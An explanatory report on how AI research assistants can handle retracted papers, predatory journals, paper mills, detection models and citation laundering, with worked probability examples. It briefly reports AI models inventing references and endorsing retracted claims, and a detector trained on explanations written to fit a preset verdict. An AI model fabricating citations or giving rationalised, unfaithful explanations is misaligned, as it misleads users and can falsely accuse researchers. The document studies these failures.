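Distinguishing between citing a retracted paper as history and citing it as support allows for legitimate uses. An assistant that could never mention retracted papers could not explain the vaccine scare. Labenbacher and colleagues similarly argue that research tools should exclude or clearly flag retracted papers by default, but that a general-purpose assistant may need to discuss them and should state their status. Some sentences will still be hard to classify, such as "Early studies reported a benefit", which could be history or support depending on what follows.

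Chauhan estimates that a system citing broadly from the literature would often score about 0.998 because retractions are rare, and recommends testing on contested topics where retractions are concentrated. The score also gives every citation equal weight, so a review that cites 20 papers and bases its conclusion on the one retracted trial among them still gets 0.95.

A bigger weakness is that the score doesn't check whether the cited papers exist. If each answer in Yao and colleagues' test had contained exactly one supporting citation, ChatGPT-4o would have scored about 0.70 and Grok 3 about 0.60. DeepSeek-V3, which invented nearly all its references, would have scored 0.99. An answer with no citations gets a perfect 1. Testers should report the score alongside a check that the references are real and support what the answer says.

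### Looking up the status when the answer is written

The audits support checking each cited paper while the assistant prepares its answer. Labenbacher and colleagues recommend this because developers can't remove retracted findings from a model that has already learned them. Checking only when a paper enters a database is less reliable, since a journal may retract the paper the next day. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, told MIT Technology Review that most academic search engines don't check retraction data in real time.

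The model would first draft an answer with citations. A separate program would then find each paper's DOI and look it up in Crossref's records, and in PubMed if the paper is biomedical. If it found a retraction, it would fetch the notice and return the date and reason to the model. The model would have to reconsider its conclusion as well as the citation, because deleting a reference while keeping the claim it supported would only hide the problem. Any retracted paper still cited in the answer would be labeled as retracted.

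This lookup would address most of the failures in the audits. The model wouldn't need to remember the retraction or decide whether to search for it, and it could get the reason from the notice. The improvement at Consensus suggests that better data can make a large difference, though the evidence covers only one product and 21 papers. The lookup would still miss retractions that publishers have recorded badly. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded Retraction Watch, avoids calling even its database comprehensive.

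To use a lookup, the assistant also has to know which paper to check. GPT-4o mini endorsed the claim about the cheetah from memory, with no citation that a program could have checked. For a factual claim like this, the assistant should first search for the research behind it and then check the status of what it finds. Here, searching for the species' name could have led to the retracted paper and its retraction notice.

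## Predatory journals and journals of low reputation

Checking for retractions helps little with a journal that never reviews its papers, since it is unlikely to retract them either. Researchers call a journal predatory if it charges authors fees but skips or misrepresents the review it promises. In *Predatory journals*, Grudniewicz, Moher and Cobey (2019) describe a woman they call Jane, who had run out of standard treatments for breast cancer. Her alternative-medicine practitioner gave her an article about vitamin infusions, and both believed it until Jane's son-in-law noticed that it came from a predatory journal. An assistant searching the web for this therapy could find the same article.

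### A definition without peer review

In 2019, 43 people from ten countries, including researchers, publishers, funders and patients, met in Ottawa and agreed on a definition of predatory journals and publishers. It describes them as "entities that prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship" and lists four signs: false or misleading information, departures from good editorial practice, a lack of transparency, and aggressive requests for papers. The definition joins the signs with "and/or", so a journal doesn't have to show all four.

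The group left out the quality of peer review, which it considered "currently impossible to assess" because many legitimate journals keep their reviews private. But an assistant needs to know whether anyone competent checked the paper, and the four signs are only indirect evidence of that. For example, a journal that invents members of its editorial board may well have invented its reviewers too, while one with a chaotic website may still have conscientious reviewers.

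New journals are hard to classify. The Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a community-run list of approved journals, admits only those that have operated for a year. *Discriminating Between Legitimate and Predatory Open Access Journals* describes a search that found 55 open-access titles in emergency medicine, 25 of which were not in any index. Some of the 25 may have been new, and at least two looked legitimate on inspection. The Ottawa group put the burden of proof on the journal. That makes sense for authors, who can submit elsewhere, but an assistant should record an unproven journal as unknown, because a lack of proof that a journal is legitimate isn't evidence against the paper.

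A regional journal with little money can look predatory. Grudniewicz and colleagues say that the difference is the intention to deceive, but they left intention out of their definition because it is hard to assess. They also treat spelling and grammar mistakes on a website as a warning sign. If a journal publishes in Indonesian or Portuguese, though, mistakes on its English pages are weak evidence about its reviewers.

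*Scientific Reports*, a Springer Nature journal, publishes about 50,000 studies a year. *La mayor revista científica del mundo dispara las alarmas* (Ansede, 2026) reports that the US National Library of Medicine is reviewing the journal's quality standards after its rapid growth. Neither size nor weak papers are among the four signs, so a journal like this isn't predatory unless it misleads people about what it does. Open access doesn't show that a journal is predatory either. As *What is wrong with MDPI* (2024) points out, predatory journals are open access because libraries would hardly buy subscriptions to them, but many legitimate journals are open access too.

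A hijacked journal is a fake that uses a real journal's name to collect papers. It easily fits the definition of a predatory journal, but software can confuse it with the original. Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, compared the references in 167,727 arXiv submissions with nine lists of suspected predatory venues. The entry for the *Journal of Scientific Computing* on Algeria's national list matched 1,719 references. At least seven other databases class that journal as legitimate, and the entry appears to refer to a clone with a different ISSN, the code that identifies a periodical.

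Matching by name can also give an article on the fake site the real journal's reputation. Comparing ISSNs prevents many of these mistakes, but fake journals sometimes misuse ISSNs too, according to *Journal indexation and predatory publishing*. An assistant should therefore also check which publisher registered the article's DOI.

### A spoof paper

In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of a fake cancer paper to 304 open-access journals and described the results in Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* The paper claimed that a molecule from a lichen slowed the growth of cancer cells more at higher doses, but its graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. The molecule was dissolved in a liquid high in alcohol, which the control cells did not receive, so the alcohol explained the whole effect.

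Of the journals that reached a decision, 157 accepted the paper and 98 rejected it. About 60% of the decisions came with no sign of peer review. Only 36 submissions drew comments on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

Bohannon had taken his targets from the DOAJ and from a list of suspected predatory publishers kept by the librarian Jeffrey Beall. Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's list accepted the paper, as did 45% of those in the DOAJ. Even if the publishers on Beall's list accepted every sound paper, acceptance would be only 1.2 times (1/0.82) as likely for a sound paper as for one as flawed as Bohannon's, so it could raise a 40% probability that a paper is sound to at most 45%. For the DOAJ publishers, acceptance would be at most 2.2 times (1/0.45) as likely, which would raise the 40% to 60%. The true figures are probably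 lower, because most errors are harder to spot than Bohannon's.

As critics noted (The Scholarly Kitchen, 2013), the test included no subscription journals, so it can't show that open-access journals review papers less carefully. The test also shows how quickly a reputation can go out of date. According to BMJ (2013), *PLOS ONE* and two Hindawi journals rejected the paper. Hindawi's new owner later retracted 11,000 of the publisher's papers.

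### How lists work and fail

Beall coined the term "predatory" and kept his list until 2017. The spoof suggests that he was good at spotting poor quality control, although almost one in five of the publishers on his list rejected the paper. But he made the judgements alone, and critics objected to his lack of transparency and to criteria such as poor English, which they said were unfair to publishers outside the US.

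The company Cabells sells access to a much larger list of predatory journals. It held 10,000 journals in 2019 and 15,000 in 2021, according to Cabells (2026), and 20,274 by the end of January 2026. Library Learning Space says that Cabells assesses journals against more than 70 criteria and keeps separate lists of reputable ones. Some of the list's recent growth came from an upgrade to the database's technology, so the growth doesn't show how fast predatory journals are multiplying.

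The DOAJ instead lists journals that meet its standards. It relies mainly on information from publishers, and in 2012 about one in five publishers on Beall's list had a journal in the directory. Its founder promised tighter criteria in response to the spoof, and its log now lists 4,352 journals removed for not following best practice.

In *Predatory journals*, the medical editors Laine, Babski and colleagues (2025) consider a comprehensive list of such journals infeasible because new entities keep appearing and disappearing. Florath found that only 4.9% of the journals in the DOAJ's withdrawal log were on any of the nine predatory lists.

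Florath also tested how far other evidence supported each list. His software combines 22 sources, including predatory lists, indexes of legitimate journals and citation databases. For each reference that matched a predatory list, he excluded that list and checked whether the software still classified the venue as predatory. It did for 98% of the matches to one small list of publishers, 64% of those to Beall's list, 20% of those to the Algerian list and none of those to three other small lists. These rates measure only agreement with the other sources, which can also be wrong. An assistant that treats a single listing as proof would get very different results depending on which list its designers chose.

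Even with all these sources, 26% of the references had no confident match, so an assistant will often have to deal with journals it has no information about.

### Screening journals with AI

Han Zhuang, Lizheng Liang and Daniel Acuña built a machine-learning model to screen journals faster than volunteers can, and published it in *Science Advances* in August 2025. They trained it on 12,869 journals in the DOAJ and 2,536 removed from it for questionable practices, according to Physics World's *Artificial intelligence could help detect ‘predatory’ journals*.

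Acuña told Beadle in *AI Helps Spot 1,000 “Questionable” Journals* that the model uses three kinds of features. It checks the content of a journal's website, such as whether it names an editorial board whose members appear in research databases. It also examines the site's design and code, because companies sometimes reuse the code for a new journal after someone exposes the old one. Third, it looks at publication and citation patterns. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025), questionable journals published unusually many articles, and their authors cited themselves more and listed more affiliations.

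The team then ran the model on 15,191 open-access journals and asked experts to review a subset of the flagged ones. Their estimates imply these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionable journals | 1,092 | 1,780 | 2,872 |
| Legitimate journals | 345 | 11,974 | 12,319 |

Acuña gives a false positive rate of about 24%, by which he means that 345 of the 1,437 flags were wrong. The model flagged only 2.8% of the legitimate journals, but it also missed 62% of the questionable ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of about 14 and raises the probability that a journal is questionable from 19% to 76%. The lack of a flag is weak evidence that a journal is sound, because it lowers that probability only from 19% to 13%.

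A wrong flag wastes some of the human auditors' time. If an assistant acted on the flags automatically, a wrong flag would harm every author in the journal and readers who never hear of their findings. If each of the 345 journals published 50 papers a year, the assistant would wrongly discount about 17,000 papers annually. Designers can set a higher threshold to avoid some of these errors, but the model would then miss even more questionable journals.

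The errors may also fall unevenly. Heavy self-citation could come from a small field with few other papers to cite, and Acuña acknowledges that a journal with a poor website may be obscure but legitimate. Website quality is becoming a weaker clue because generative AI makes it easy to produce a polished site with convincing policies. Acuña, who has founded a company that offers the tool, says people should make the final decision.

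### Dubious impact factors

Many readers judge a journal by its impact factor, which is roughly the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. Clarivate calculates the best-known version, but other companies sell imitations. *The shocking story of fake journal impact factors and bogus journals* describes five companies that were already issuing bogus figures in 2013. According to a headline in Retraction Watch's weekly roundup in December 2026, 20,000 journals boast dubious impact factors. An assistant should therefore never accept an impact factor from a journal's own website.

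Real impact factors can also mislead. Retraction Watch (2025) reported that in June 2025 Clarivate withheld them from 20 journals for excessive self-citation and "citation stacking", and that nearly half of these journals belonged to well-known publishers. According to a Chinese news report, *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍，部分期刊影响因子被夸大* (许, 2026), suspected fabricated papers may also have raised one cancer journal's citation rate by 10% to 21% a year.

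### How often assistants cite these journals

Nobody appears to have measured how often AI assistants cite predatory journals, and the closest evidence concerns human authors. Florath found that 0.068% of the references in the arXiv submissions matched at least one predatory list, and that 1.15% of submissions cited at least one venue that his software classified as predatory. Both figures depend on incomplete lists. When he added journals withdrawn from the DOAJ as evidence, the number of references classified as predatory rose from 2,197 to 6,056.

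Most of these submissions were in computer science and physics, and medicine may be worse. *Medical articles in questionable journals are less impactful* (2022) reports that other researchers still cite such articles extensively. An assistant could cite them more often than researchers do because their full text is free, while many better articles are behind paywalls, and because, as Acuña notes, Google Scholar does little to filter its sources. Testers could check this by comparing an assistant's citations with several journal lists and confirming the matches by ISSN.

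### Who bears the cost of a discount

The main objection to discounting papers by their journal's reputation is that it falls hardest on researchers in poorer countries and on work published in languages other than English. Acuña says that many authors in questionable journals are from the Global South. The research-integrity investigator Jennifer Byrne told Lius, in *AI Helps Flag Potentially Problematic Journals for the First Time*, that some publish there because they can't afford the fees at mainstream journals, so good papers can appear in bad journals.

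Science reports that Aline Noutcha, a biologist in Nigeria, submitted a study of a mosquito that carries West Nile virus to a journal she believed was free. The publisher asked for $150 after accepting the paper, and she eventually persuaded a friend in the United States to pay $90. The journal's conduct is no evidence against her data. If few others have studied that mosquito in Nigeria, an assistant that filters out the paper also harms the Nigerian readers who need it.

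An assistant might also learn to judge a journal by its country. Among journals that reached a decision on the spoof paper, 81% of those based in India accepted it, compared with 53% of those based in the United States. But these were fee-charging journals chosen partly from a list of suspected predatory journals, and 15 of the Indian ones rejected the paper. Once an assistant knows how a journal handles review, the journal's country should add little or nothing to the assessment.

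Bad sources harm readers, and patients can't be expected to check a journal's credentials. Laine and colleagues warn that predatory journals endanger the public by spreading unvetted health information. This is a good reason for an assistant to tell readers when a paper probably had no peer review. It doesn't justify trusting a paper less because of its journal's language, location or lack of fame, which would add to any preference the model already has for prestigious venues.

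### No review or low prestige

Acceptance counts as evidence because someone assessed the paper and could have rejected it. A paper from a journal that accepts everything therefore deserves the same treatment as a preprint. An obscure journal with competent reviewers still provides the evidence that review supplies. For a claim that starts at 40%, the invented acceptance rates from earlier (60% for true claims, 40% for false ones) give these results:

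| What the assistant knows about the journal | Likelihood ratio for acceptance | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| It reviews papers at these rates | 1.5 | 50% |
| There is a 30% chance that it accepts everything | 1.24 | 45% |
| It accepts everything | 1 | 40% |

A journal's prestige is a poor substitute for knowing how it reviews papers. For *Peer Review Quality and Transparency of the Peer-Review Process*, Wicherts (2016) asked 231 authors to rate how openly the journals that had published them described their review process. Higher ratings were associated with better review but not with the journals' impact factors. If a journal publishes its reviews, an assistant can check directly whether the reviewers addressed the science. In Bohannon's test, most reviews covered only layout, formatting and language, and such reviews add almost nothing to a paper's credibility.

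An assistant may still have reason to start below 40% if predatory journals attract weaker papers. *The Quality of Statistical Reporting and Data Presentation in Predatory Dental Journals* found worse statistical reporting in predatory dental journals than in others. But an assistant can examine a paper's statistics directly, and after doing so it shouldn't count the same weakness again because of the journal.

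## Paper mills and the detection of their products

Paper mills are businesses that produce fabricated or formulaic papers and sell authorship on them. Their customers often need a publication that an employer will count, so mills target indexed journals with real reviewers. As a result, filtering papers by journal lets many mill papers through.

### How a mill works

*Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (Scancar, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) describes how paper mills usually work. A mill starts from a template of ready-made sentences with gaps for the technical terms, so a text about one gene and one tumour can be reused for many others. It adds invented data or recycled images, then sells authorship to people who may never have worked together. It may submit the manuscript to several journals at once until one accepts it. Some mills may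 also bribe editors, and at least one has charged more for journals with higher impact factors.

Many sellers advertise openly. Pirelli (2026), in *Opening Pandora's box*, collected more than 4,000 titles and topics offered for sale on over 200 social media channels, and matched them to 2,062 papers in 366 conference proceedings of the engineering society IEEE. These made up 23.5% of the papers at one conference. The true numbers are probably higher, because Pirelli could find only papers advertised on those channels.

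Other businesses act as brokers between mills and journals. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) uses archived web pages to track one called ARDA, which lists journals where it guarantees publication. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024, and 188 different journals appeared on it over that time. More than half of them were in Scopus, one of the databases that institutions use to decide which publications count.

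Scopus later dropped 13 (33%) of the 39 journals it covered that were on ARDA's list in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all the journals it covered. But in May 2021 ARDA took a group of dropped journals off its list and replaced them with new ones. This "journal hopping", as Richardson and colleagues call it, is another reason lists of bad journals go out of date. The papers can be easier to spot than the journals. One of ARDA's journals, on HIV/AIDS care, published an article about roasting hazelnuts, and an assistant could notice that mismatch from the title alone.

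### How many, and how fast

Richardson and colleagues combined experts' lists of suspected paper mill articles, which gave them 32,786 in total. The number of these articles published each year doubled every 1.5 years, while the number of retracted papers doubled every 3.3 years and the scientific literature as a whole doubled every 15 years.

These figures count only detected papers. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that if investigators search harder each year, the number of known mill papers will rise faster than the total. They also report a consensus among experts that most mill papers remain undetected.

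Estimates of the overall share vary. Scancar and colleagues cite a figure of 3% for biology and medicine. In the IAI TV interview *John Ioannidis*, the Stanford professor of medicine cites an estimate that 5.8% of biomedical papers published in 2023 were entirely fake. Some subjects are much worse affected than others. Richardson and colleagues compared several closely related areas of RNA biology. Journals corrected papers in these areas at similar rates, about 1.5% to 2.5%, but retracted only about 0.1% of papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, compared with about 4% of papers on microRNAs and cancer.

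### Formulaic papers from real data

A paper mill can use real data instead of inventing it. The US government's National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), for example, interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years, and anyone can download the results. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* points out that using such a respected source gives a paper instant credibility.

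The latest NHANES survey has over 700 variables. If someone tested 700 variables that had nothing to do with depression, about 35 would still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance, and each could become a separate paper. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) reports a search that found 341 NHANES papers linking a single factor to a single health condition, in 147 journals. About four appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, followed by 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

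Depression was the most popular condition, with 28 papers that each reported a different significant association or used different data. Suchak and colleagues treated the 28 results as one set and applied a standard correction for multiple tests:

adjusted p = p × m × c / k

Here p is the published p-value, m is the number of tests (28), and k is the result's rank, starting from the smallest p-value. The factor c allows for related tests and equals 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/28, or about 3.93. The link with inflammatory bowel disease had a p-value of 0.002 and ranked 13th, so its adjusted value is 0.017 and it remains significant. The link with muscle mass had a p-value of 0.008 and ranked 15th, which gives 0.059, just above the threshold. Only 13 of the 28 results remain significant after the adjustment.

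The other 15 associations may still be real, since the correction only shows that the evidence for them is weak. The correction could also be too lenient, because nobody knows how many unpublished tests the researchers ran. Suchak and colleagues don't claim that mills wrote all these papers, but whoever wrote them, an assistant can treat a lone association from a large public dataset as a hypothesis that needs testing on other data. It can also check whether a paper used all the available years of data, which only four of 14 papers on one index of inflammation did.

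Formulaic papers can also create false agreement. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* reports 411 NHANES papers that paired the same factor and condition as another paper. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Three pairings had six papers each. An assistant that finds six such papers may count them as six independent confirmations, even though they all use data from the same survey.

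The *Journal of Global Health’s Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes a wave of low-quality genetic studies based on UK Biobank, similar to the one based on NHANES. GRADE Working Group's *Do you Know Where Your Data are Coming From?* (2026) summarises a study in which Spick and colleagues compared the number of papers from 36 health datasets with a forecast from pre-2023 trends. It describes the surge in formulaic papers as possibly systematic, AI-assisted and accelerating.

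### Tortured phrases, copied images and wrong reagents

The simplest detectors look for mistakes that mills leave behind. Some mills copy existing papers and run them through paraphrasing software to avoid plagiarism checks. The software replaces technical terms with odd synonyms, such as "bosom peril" for breast cancer. Researchers call these "tortured phrases", and a program called the Problematic Paper Screener searches for them. Using its results, Richardson and colleagues identified 183 IEEE conferences that had published such papers far more often than chance would predict. At least seven conference series did so in every year they were held.

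A tortured phrase is strong evidence that someone disguised the text, though a bad translation can occasionally produce one. Screening for these phrases is easy to evade, because a modern language model can paraphrase a paper in correct English. An assistant should therefore take a tortured phrase seriously, but treat the absence of such phrases in a recent paper as almost no evidence that the paper is genuine.

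**Duplicated images** are another shortcut. Two papers may show the same photograph of cells but describe it as the result of different experiments. Richardson and colleagues collected reports of this from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and linked every pair of papers that shared an image. This produced a network of 2,213 papers, of which journals had retracted only 34%. Papers that shared images were usually from the same few years and publishers, which suggests that mills produced them in batches from a common stock of images.

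Image checks miss papers without photographs, and a mill can now generate a new image for each paper. Duplication can also be an innocent mistake. Richardson and colleagues cite a study of more than 20,000 articles, 3.8% of which had inappropriately duplicated images. At least half of those cases looked deliberate, but the rest may not have been.

**Wrong reagents** are harder to disguise for someone who doesn't understand the science. A paper may list a short DNA sequence as targeting one gene when a database search shows that it matches another gene or none. It may also name a cell line that other researchers have shown to be misidentified. An assistant with access to the databases could run these checks. Honest laboratories make such errors too, but the affected experiment is unreliable either way.

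### Resemblance to known mill papers

Scancar and colleagues tried to detect the templates themselves, using only titles and abstracts. They trained BERT, a small language model, to distinguish 2,202 retracted cancer papers that Retraction Watch had labelled as paper mill products from an equal number of presumably genuine ones. The model scores each sentence separately and flags a paper based on the average score.

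In a test on papers not used to train it, the model caught 239 of 276 mill papers (a sensitivity of 87%) and correctly passed 263 of 275 genuine ones (a specificity of 96%). In a second test, on suspected mill papers that image experts had identified, sensitivity was again 87% and specificity was 99%. The model also flagged about 72% of 873 papers that other researchers had criticised for wrong DNA sequences or cell lines, although it had no information about those errors.

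The team then ran the model on 2.6 million cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024, and it flagged 261,245 of them (9.87%). The flagged share rose from around 1% in the early 2000s to over 15% in the early 2020s. It passed 10% in 2022 among the top tenth of journals by impact factor. The model flagged about 10% of the cancer papers published by each of Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley. Publication in a famous journal or by a large publisher therefore doesn't guarantee that a paper didn't come from a mill.

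The flagged share isn't the same as the share of mill papers, because the model misses some and wrongly flags others:

flagged share = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Here p is the true share. A flagged share of 9.87% implies that about 7% of the papers came from mills if the specificity is 96%, as in the first test, and about 10% if it is 99%, as in the second. The higher specificity may be closer to the truth, at least for older papers, because a model that wrongly flagged 4% of genuine papers could hardly have flagged only 1% of papers from the early 2000s.

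A more serious doubt is whether the model wrongly flags honest papers from China. It flagged 36% of cancer papers from China and 2% of those from the United States. Most of the known mill papers came from China, while the genuine papers were mainly from Nordic countries, Taiwan and four elite journals. Only 101 of the 2,202 genuine papers used for development were from Chinese institutions, all in the elite journals. The tests therefore can't show how often the model flags an ordinary, honest paper from a Chinese hospital.

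Scancar and colleagues reply that the model doesn't seem to flag Chinese writing indiscriminately, because 90% of the mill papers it missed had Chinese first authors, compared with 47% of all the papers in the tests. But half of the papers in the tests were genuine, and few of those were likely to have Chinese first authors, so about 90% of the mill papers probably did. The model therefore seems to have missed mill papers with Chinese first authors at roughly the same rate as other mill papers, which is weak evidence of how it treats genuine papers.

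Mills can also change their templates. The number of flagged papers levelled off after 2022, and Scancar and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: publishers may have blocked more mill papers, mills may have switched to AI-written text, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers. Three journals already use the model to screen submissions, and they don't tell authors when a paper is flagged, so that mills can't learn which templates to drop.

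### Networks of authors and editors

A paper mill can rewrite its text more easily than it can replace the people who get its papers accepted. *PLOS ONE* names the editor who handled each article, so Richardson and colleagues could count how many of each editor's accepted papers were later retracted. They compared this count with the number expected by chance, given the retraction rate in each year. They did the same for papers criticised on PubPeer, and also looked for authors whose papers kept going to the same suspicious editors.

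The team identified 45 people in this way (0.25% of the journal's editors). These editors had handled 1.3% of its articles but 30% of its retracted ones. The journal had retracted roughly 6% of the papers they accepted, compared with about 0.2% of those accepted by other editors. Some of this gap is inevitable, because the team selected most of these editors for the retracted or criticised papers they had handled. But the search also found a group of editors in four countries who sent most of their own submissions to one another. More than half of the papers this group accepted have since been retracted.

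This method can reveal a compromised review process even when the paper looks sound. But it needs many papers per editor, and most journals don't name the editor who handled each one. It also finds a group only after others have exposed some of its papers. Mills can respond by using new editors or moving to another journal. An honest author may also have been assigned a suspicious editor by chance, so the connection is a reason to check the paper's data rather than evidence about its author.

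Affiliations can provide a similar clue. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who listed the "Pharmakon Neuroscience Network", which investigators suspect of being a mill. A high citation count doesn't show that a suspicious paper is genuine. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of over 33,000 cancer articles, the suspect ones had unusually many citations but few readers.

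### Language models as detectors

*Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to predict whether a biomedical paper will be retracted and to explain why. The model reads the paper's title and abstract, and its authors, their institutions and the journal, each with a reputation rating based mainly on citations. To build the training set, the team gave a larger model the correct verdict for each paper and asked it to write a supporting explanation. For retracted papers, they told it to make "a firm case" for retraction. The smaller model then learned to produce both the verdict and the explanation.

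The larger model wrote the explanations to fit a verdict it already had, so they may not mention the real reason for the retraction. An assistant that repeated one could accuse researchers of something nobody has found.

Chen and colleagues measured Pub-Guard-LLM's performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of its flags that are correct with the share of retracted papers that it flags. It scored 69% on papers about a range of diseases and 76% to 82% on papers about four cancers that were not in its training data. Models of similar size without Pub-Guard-LLM's training scored between 12% and 38% on the papers about a range of diseases, partly because they tended to classify every paper as sound.

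In that test, 22% of the papers had been retracted, far more than in real life. If 69% of the papers the model flagged had been retracted, and it caught 69% of all the retracted papers, then it also flagged about 9% of the papers that hadn't been retracted. With the same catch rate and false-flag rate, but only 0.2% of papers retracted, about 1.5% of the flagged papers would be retracted ones. Some of the other flagged papers may deserve retraction, but the test can't show how many.

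The ratings of authors, institutions and journals improved the model's predictions but also introduced bias, and reducing the bias made the predictions less accurate. An author with few citations may be young, or work at a hospital with little money for research. If an assistant already discounts a paper because of its journal, discounting it again because this model flagged it partly counts the journal twice.

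### Signs of AI writing

Editors increasingly complain about AI-written papers. In Marketplace's *AI in academic journal submissions is hurting the credibility of research itself* (2026), journal editor Anna Wexler calls it "a little bit depressing and disheartening" to see colleagues submit them. An October 2026 headline in Retraction Watch's weekly roundup describes AI as flooding medical journals with "meaningless" research. These complaints might seem like a reason for an assistant to distrust any paper that reads as if a language model wrote it.

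Treating signs of AI use as evidence that a paper is fake would be a mistake, because most biomedical papers now show them. *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) summarises a study by Holzwarth and colleagues, who used shifts in word frequency to estimate AI use at 52% for open-access papers from 2024 and 89% for those from December 2025. Even if every fake paper showed these signs, they would be only about 1.1 times as common among fake papers as among genuine ones. The method also can't distinguish corrected grammar from fully generated text, a limitation that the researcher Andrew Gray stresses in *90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. In countries where most people are not native English speakers, 72% of papers from 2025 showed signs of AI use, compared with 37% elsewhere, so a penalty for AI style would mostly fall on authors who needed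 help with their English.

Invented references are a more useful sign. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and his team checked 125 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers (interview with 林, 2026, *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*). They found about 4 invented references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 57 per 10,000 in early 2026. In one cancer paper, 18 of the 30 references they could check did not exist. Publishers had neither corrected nor retracted 98.4% of the affected papers.

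An assistant can look up a paper's references before relying on the paper, and should discount any statement whose only source can't be found. But a single invented reference is weak evidence of fraud. Topaz began the project after an AI tool added one to his own commentary. He missed it despite checking the commentary several times, and a journal editor noticed it. Mills can easily adapt to this check by looking up their references too.

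### How often a flag is right

The probability that a flagged paper is fake depends on how common fake papers are, whichever method the detector uses. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake papers and wrongly flags 5% of genuine ones. In a field with 10,000 papers, 3% of them fake, it would flag 270 of the 300 fake papers and 485 of the 9,700 genuine ones. Only 270 of the 755 flagged papers, or 36%, would be fake.

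| Share of papers that are fake | Fake papers flagged (per 10,000) | Genuine papers flagged | Chance that a flagged paper is fake | Chance that an unflagged paper is fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 270 | 485 | 36% | 0.3% |
| 5.8% | 522 | 471 | 53% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 1,800 | 400 | 82% | 2.6% |

The detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 18 (0.90/0.05) in every row, but the starting odds differ. Scancar and colleagues make the same calculation for their own model and find that, if 10% of cancer papers come from mills, about 30% of its flags are wrong.

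An assistant therefore needs a reasonable estimate of the share of fake papers in the field, and it should get that estimate from a source other than the detector it is about to use. If it assumed that 36% of Chinese cancer papers are fake because the BMJ model flagged that many, and then applied the same model to one of those papers, it would count the same evidence twice.

A second detector helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two independent flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 18, would raise the probability that a paper came from a mill from 3% to 91%. But two models trained on the same retracted abstracts will tend to flag the same genuine papers, so the second flag may add very little. A copied image and a wrong DNA sequence are much closer to independent evidence.

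### What to do with a flagged paper

A flag should lower the weight of the paper's result. In the earlier example, a claim had a 40% chance of being true, and a positive result from an honest study would raise that to 67%. If there is a 36% chance that the authors invented the data, and invented data always support the claim, the result raises the probability to only 50%. If the chance of invention is 82%, the result raises it to 42%. As with a retraction for fabrication, the probability never falls below the original 40%.

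The assistant should then look for support from other authors who collected their own data. Another analysis of the same public dataset doesn't count, and neither does a paper that shares images or authors with the flagged one. If independent studies agree, the assistant can base its answer on them without settling whether the flagged paper is genuine. If the flagged paper is the only evidence, the assistant should say that the claim is unconfirmed.

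An AI assistant should not call a named paper fraudulent because of a detection score. In the first row of the table, almost two-thirds of such accusations would be false, and users would read them before the authors could respond. Scancar and colleagues also warn that their model may flag original work that a mill later copied. The journals that use their model never reject a paper on the score alone, and people make the final decision after looking for other evidence.

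An assistant can report evidence that the user can check, such as a retraction notice, a reference that doesn't exist, or a PubPeer comment that shows the same image in two papers. If a user asks why the assistant gave a paper little weight, it can say that an automated screen flagged the paper as similar to retracted ones, and that the screen also flags many genuine papers.

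## Citation laundering

Citation laundering happens when a weak or false claim gains apparent support as more respectable publications cite it. A guess in one paper may reappear as a finding in the next, and then as background knowledge in a review. This can happen without anyone lying, because each author may simply trust the one before. As a result, papers that look like independent support for a claim may only be repeating one another.

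An honest misreading of a source can look like citation laundering. *MyCites* cites a check of 306 ecology citations, 7.2% of which pointed to an article that did not support the statement at all. A misreading becomes laundering when later authors repeat it and cite the paper where it first appeared.

Citation padding means adding references to raise someone's citation count. It inflates that person's reputation, unlike laundering, which inflates the reputation of a claim. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* describes 73 papers that each gave at least 17 citations to the same researcher, who had not written any of the 73. All but one of the papers appeared in a single journal.

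An assistant can often catch an invented reference by looking it up, and can often catch a misreading by opening the cited paper. To detect laundering, it may have to trace a claim back through several papers.

### How a claim about muscle disease gained authority

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one such claim about inclusion body myositis, a disease that damages muscle. Many papers stated that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and injures them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them.

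Four influential papers reported data supporting the claim. All came from one laboratory, and two probably described mostly the same data. Six other papers reported data that weakened or contradicted it. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients and found no affected fibres in 28. The other seven each had five or fewer affected fibres, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

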